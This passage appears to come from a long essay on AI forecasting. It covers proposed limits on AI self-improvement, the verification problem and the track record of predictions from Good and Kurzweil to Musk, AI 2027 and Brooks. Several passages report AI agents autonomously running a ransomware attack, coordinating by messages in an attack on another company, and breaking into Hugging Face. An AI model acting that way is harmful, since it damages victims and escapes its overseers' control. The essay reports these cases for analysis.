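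Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, the hope of profit and President Trump's opposition stand in the way. The law is another obstacle, because a court may treat rivals that agree to produce less as a cartel. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Governments could remove this obstacle by changing the law.

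Amodei now wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks Congress for five kinds of rule, including a speed limit on self-improvement. The limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety work.

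Such a rule would directly limit the speed of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four generations of self-improvement a year, however clever its models became. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a bigger gain than the last, but each generation would take at least 90 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

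OpenAI proposed a different limit on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants to cap how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to raise the cap as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. UA.News notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

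David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, questions the motives behind Amodei's plan. He calls it "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford audits and small ones can't. He is objecting to how the rules are designed, which doesn't show that the industry is beyond control. Exempting small companies would partly address his objection, though some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

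China is a harder problem. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, a six-week pause would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead, and a year-long pause could use up all of it. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to stopping is about China and how much is about the benefits he expects from AI.

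An international limit would also need inspection. Infobae reports that Amodei compares such a limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and considers it barely possible. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking that would take inspectors or monitoring equipment on site. Mowshowitz says that even the evaluators American companies invited in aren't getting all the access they were promised.

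Some AI is also outside the control of any leading company. Shivam describes a report by the security firm Sysdig of a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out with no person at the keyboard. If anyone can download the model behind such an attack, its developer can't switch it off. An agreement among all the leading companies would stop more capable models from appearing, but it wouldn't recall the ones already in circulation.

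### Surprising results and a steady trend

The other claim is that we can no longer foresee what AI will do, which is close to Vinge's definition of the singularity. But we can foresee a trend without foreseeing each event, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. So the surprises of 2026 are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, even though few people expected hundreds of agents to organize an attack on another company.

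Amodei made this distinction in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood excerpts. He wrote that the public swings between believing that AI progress has stalled and believing that a breakthrough will change everything, while AI's abilities keep improving smoothly. Lockwood's page also includes the objection that people have reinterpreted this trend so that it survives, as they did with Moore's Law. A trend predicts very little if its defenders can always find a new measure that stays smooth.

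METR's time horizon is a fairer test, because METR published its method beforehand. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at the 131-day or 89-day doubling time from METR's January estimates would have predicted a horizon of between 24 and 48 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. The measured horizon was about a working week, so a simple extrapolation did well.

Someone who knew the trend still couldn't have predicted from it when agents would become able to break into Hugging Face. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, and one failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Small, steady gains in reliability can therefore take an attack from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Real agents can recover from some failures, so this change may come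 earlier than calculated here.

Forecasters also tend to measure one agent at a time, and no chart of individual models would have shown the messages between the agents in July. Karpathy had warned about this kind of effect in January, but he could not say where or when it would occur.

### Is disagreement a loss of foresight?

Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, while others expect even human-level AI to take decades. One might say this disagreement shows that the loss of foresight Vinge described has already happened.

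But experts have disagreed about AI for as long as the field has existed, even when computers could barely play chess. Their disagreement today is evidence of a loss of predictability only if forecasters could once see further ahead than they can now. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to cause that loss, and much of today's disagreement has a more ordinary cause. For example, estimates of the return to AI research fall on both sides of the boundary between slowing down and speeding up, so two forecasters can agree about how the process works and still expect very different futures.

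Better data could narrow that disagreement. Companies could publish more about how their research is speeding up, and a few more years of results will rule out some of the forecasts. Nobody has shown that we have reached the point described in the strong event horizon claim, where AI is so unpredictable that no amount of data about the present would help.

But forecasters may see less far ahead as AI progress speeds up, even if they can still predict some of it. Suppose a forecaster can see three doublings of AI's abilities ahead. When the doubling time was about seven months, that gave about 21 months' notice. At four months, it gives a year, so a legislature that takes two years to pass a law would have a forecast for only the first half of that time.

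## How have such forecasts fared?

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, so the record should give some idea of how far ahead people can predict it. The fairest way to score both enthusiasts and sceptics is to compare exactly what they predicted with what had happened by the date they gave, which is impossible if they gave no date.

### From Good to Kurzweil

Good gave several dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) traced in a study of early AI predictions. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. All those dates passed without such a machine. In the eight years from 1962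 to 1970, his best guess moved 16 years later.

Some famous misses look different in context. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do". But Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Simon did miss badly in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty. A 1970 magazine article quoted another AI pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He denied saying it, and the article contains other serious errors, so the quote shouldn't count against him.

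Others in the field were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years. After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so the field has not continually promised it within 20 years.

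Vinge opened his essay by saying that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He later wrote that he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with a note from 2003 saying that this range still seemed reasonable. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

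Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second by the early 2030s, and the world to spend $10¹² a year on computing. That spending would add capacity for 10²⁶ calculations a second each year, about as much as he estimated for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

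The 2045 date is much less precise than it looks. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years would take 30 doublings, or one about every five months, which is far faster than Moore's Law. AI Impacts also finds no clear reason why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity rather than in the early 2030s, when new computers would first match that capacity.

His 2029 date is easier to check, because he has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by then. In the test, judges try to tell the computer from a person by conversation. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A win for Kurzweil would not prove that human-level AI had arrived, since a program might talk convincingly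 for hours and still be unable to do most jobs.

Ratings of Kurzweil's accuracy depend on who assesses him. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026) credits him with 86%, but its writer calls him "my mentor". Volunteers who checked his 1999 predictions for 2019 judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on the rest, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Many of the worst misses were about virtual reality, so they are weaker evidence about his AI forecasts, but they still suggest that he tends to expect things too early.

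### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". Both dates have passed. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026), which is openly hostile to him, reports that he then moved his date for AGI from 2025 to 2026, and that every year from 2019 to 2025 he promised Tesla would deliver full self-driving by the end of the year.

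At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be "no later than next year". His outer limit had been two years away in 2024, and it was still almost two years away. He also repeated his forecast of AI smarter than all of humanity together, this time by 2030 or 2031.

The new forecast can't be fully judged until the end of 2027, but it looks almost certain to miss the first of its two dates, since OpenAI's agents were still failing most half-day research tasks in October. Musk could cite the year's results in mathematics, but "smarter than any human" has to mean more than beating people in particular fields, since computers could already do that in chess in the 1990s.

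### *AI 2027*

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows within a few years of publication. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and had a good forecasting record. His 2021 blog post about the coming years reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's writer also worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge.

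A scenario this detailed was never likely to come true in full. If it contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 12%. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so the dates are a fairer test of the forecast than the plot is.

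One of AI 2027's early predictions was that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that the best score was 80% in August and 82% at the end of September, and calls this remarkably close. Strictly, the prediction missed by a little. OpenAI later found that many of the problems models often failed had faulty tests, so the last few points were a poor measure of coding ability.

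In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions and found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months and happen around March 2028. The project also admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial showing that AI slowed programmers down.

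Despite that result, the forecasters then moved their dates closer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project's next update moved its dates slightly closer again. Kokotajlo's median had already been much later than the scenario's date, so progress at 65% of the scenario's very fast pace was still faster than he had come to expect.

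### The sceptics' misses

Sceptics have so far been right that human-level AI would not arrive by the dates enthusiasts predicted, but they have often been wrong about particular abilities. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

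LeCun made a bolder claim in a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022. He said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This counts against his judgement of language models' limits, though it doesn't refute his general view that they won't reach human-level intelligence.

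Brooks has done more than most sceptics to make his forecasts checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of them and promised to score it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit that prediction well, though he says he had no idea it would be them.

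His clearest miss was predicting that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already does this in several cities. Brooks (2026) replies in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Waymo's cars aren't what people had promised, because remote staff advise them when they get stuck. That is a fair description of the technology, but his prediction was about a driverless service, and nobody is driving the cars, so by his exact words he was wrong by many years.

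His forecasts of how quickly new technology spreads have done better. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and Waymo was aiming for only about ten in 2026. He also predicted that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He says nobody has yet given a solid demonstration of a robot helping with even one of these tasks.

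A delay of any length favours forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain date over forecasts that it will happen by then. Musk's two-year forecasts can also fail every two years, while a forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be proved wrong before then unless AGI comes early. Simply counting misses would therefore make the sceptics look better than they should.

Even forecasts one year ahead are hard. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That may be a respectable score if the forecasts were bold, but nobody can tell without stated probabilities. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions from both sides. They concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit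 models do better than expert judgement. The success of METR's trend line in 2026 fits that conclusion.

### When do forecasters expect AGI now?

Current forecasts range over almost a century, largely because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
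| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test and three other tests, including a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
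| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Even if everyone agreed that AI would pass a long Turing test in 2029, outperform top professionals at every desk job in 2045, and work as a plumber in 2060, they could still forecast AGI for any of those years, depending on which milestone they called AGI.

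The AI Impacts survey shows that wording can matter even more. The group asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts, some about tasks and others about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Yet the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. People seem to imagine something harder when they think about whole jobs, and neither date deserves much confidence until someone explains the gap.

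The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI is conditional. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the 2050 date applies only if that happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's view comes to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition. These dates may be too late, since experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks. But the definition of AGI covers whole professions, and AI has advanced much faster on benchmarks than in ordinary work.

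Forecasts can also change quickly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) says that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. But the 2033 date is the Metaculus figure from February 2026, and the scorecard's table lists a later date for AI researchers. Part of the apparent shift may come from comparing different groups.

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported the survey in March 2025, when the best models could handle tasks that took people about an hour. AGI hasn't arrived, so the respondents haven't been proved wrong. But the result is now mainly of historical interest, because they were judging much weaker systems and companies have since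 changed their training methods. The institute's 2026 panel is newer, but it was asked when AGI would come, not which methods would produce it. Some prominent critics haven't changed their minds. Marcus wrote in July 2026 that superintelligence would "most likely not" come this decade.

### Who gains from the forecasts?

Musk has an unusually large financial interest in people believing him. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could give him shares worth about a trillion dollars over ten years. One of its targets is to deliver a million robots, and to earn the whole package he must also raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion. Early in 2026 Electrek put Tesla's value at about $1.5 trillion and argued that investors pay that much for a carmaker with falling sales only because they see it as an AI and robotics company. Musk also told his Davos audience that,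 for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", but that is a poor rule for forecasting.

AI companies need investors too. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic published a share prospectus in October. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". He thinks even AI companies' warnings of danger help sell the technology, since a company that calls its product too dangerous for others to handle makes everyone depend on it.

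Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Barfield that people who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to work at the companies using them. Company staff would then be more optimistic than academics even if their forecasts were sincere and unaffected by the share price. Money doesn't explain every early date, either. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares.

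Critics have interests of their own. Brooks co-founded the robot company Robust AI, which republished his predictions on its website. In the update where he criticizes Waymo for relying on remote staff, he adds that his own company's robots need none and "just work". He also forecasts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanical systems, and Robust AI sells robots on wheels. Marcus helped found the same company and has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to them. All three would lose standing if language models reached human-level intelligence, and LeCun's company might fail.

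A forecast deserves less weight when the speaker has an interest in making it, and a simple calculation shows how much less. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive next year, and then someone says it will. If the speaker is an impartial expert who would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise to 47%. If the speaker is selling shares and would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise only to 12%.

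But it shouldn't fall below 10%. The seller's interest makes the announcement almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make AGI any less likely. A critic needs evidence about AI to show that Musk is wrong, and Musk would need the same to answer Brooks or LeCun. Interests matter most when outsiders can't check a claim, as with Anthropic's redacted data, and hardly matter for a mathematical proof that anyone can verify.

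Bets can give forecasters a reason to be accurate. In 2024, Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk did not take the bet, though losing would have cost him very little compared with what he stands to gain from Tesla's share price.
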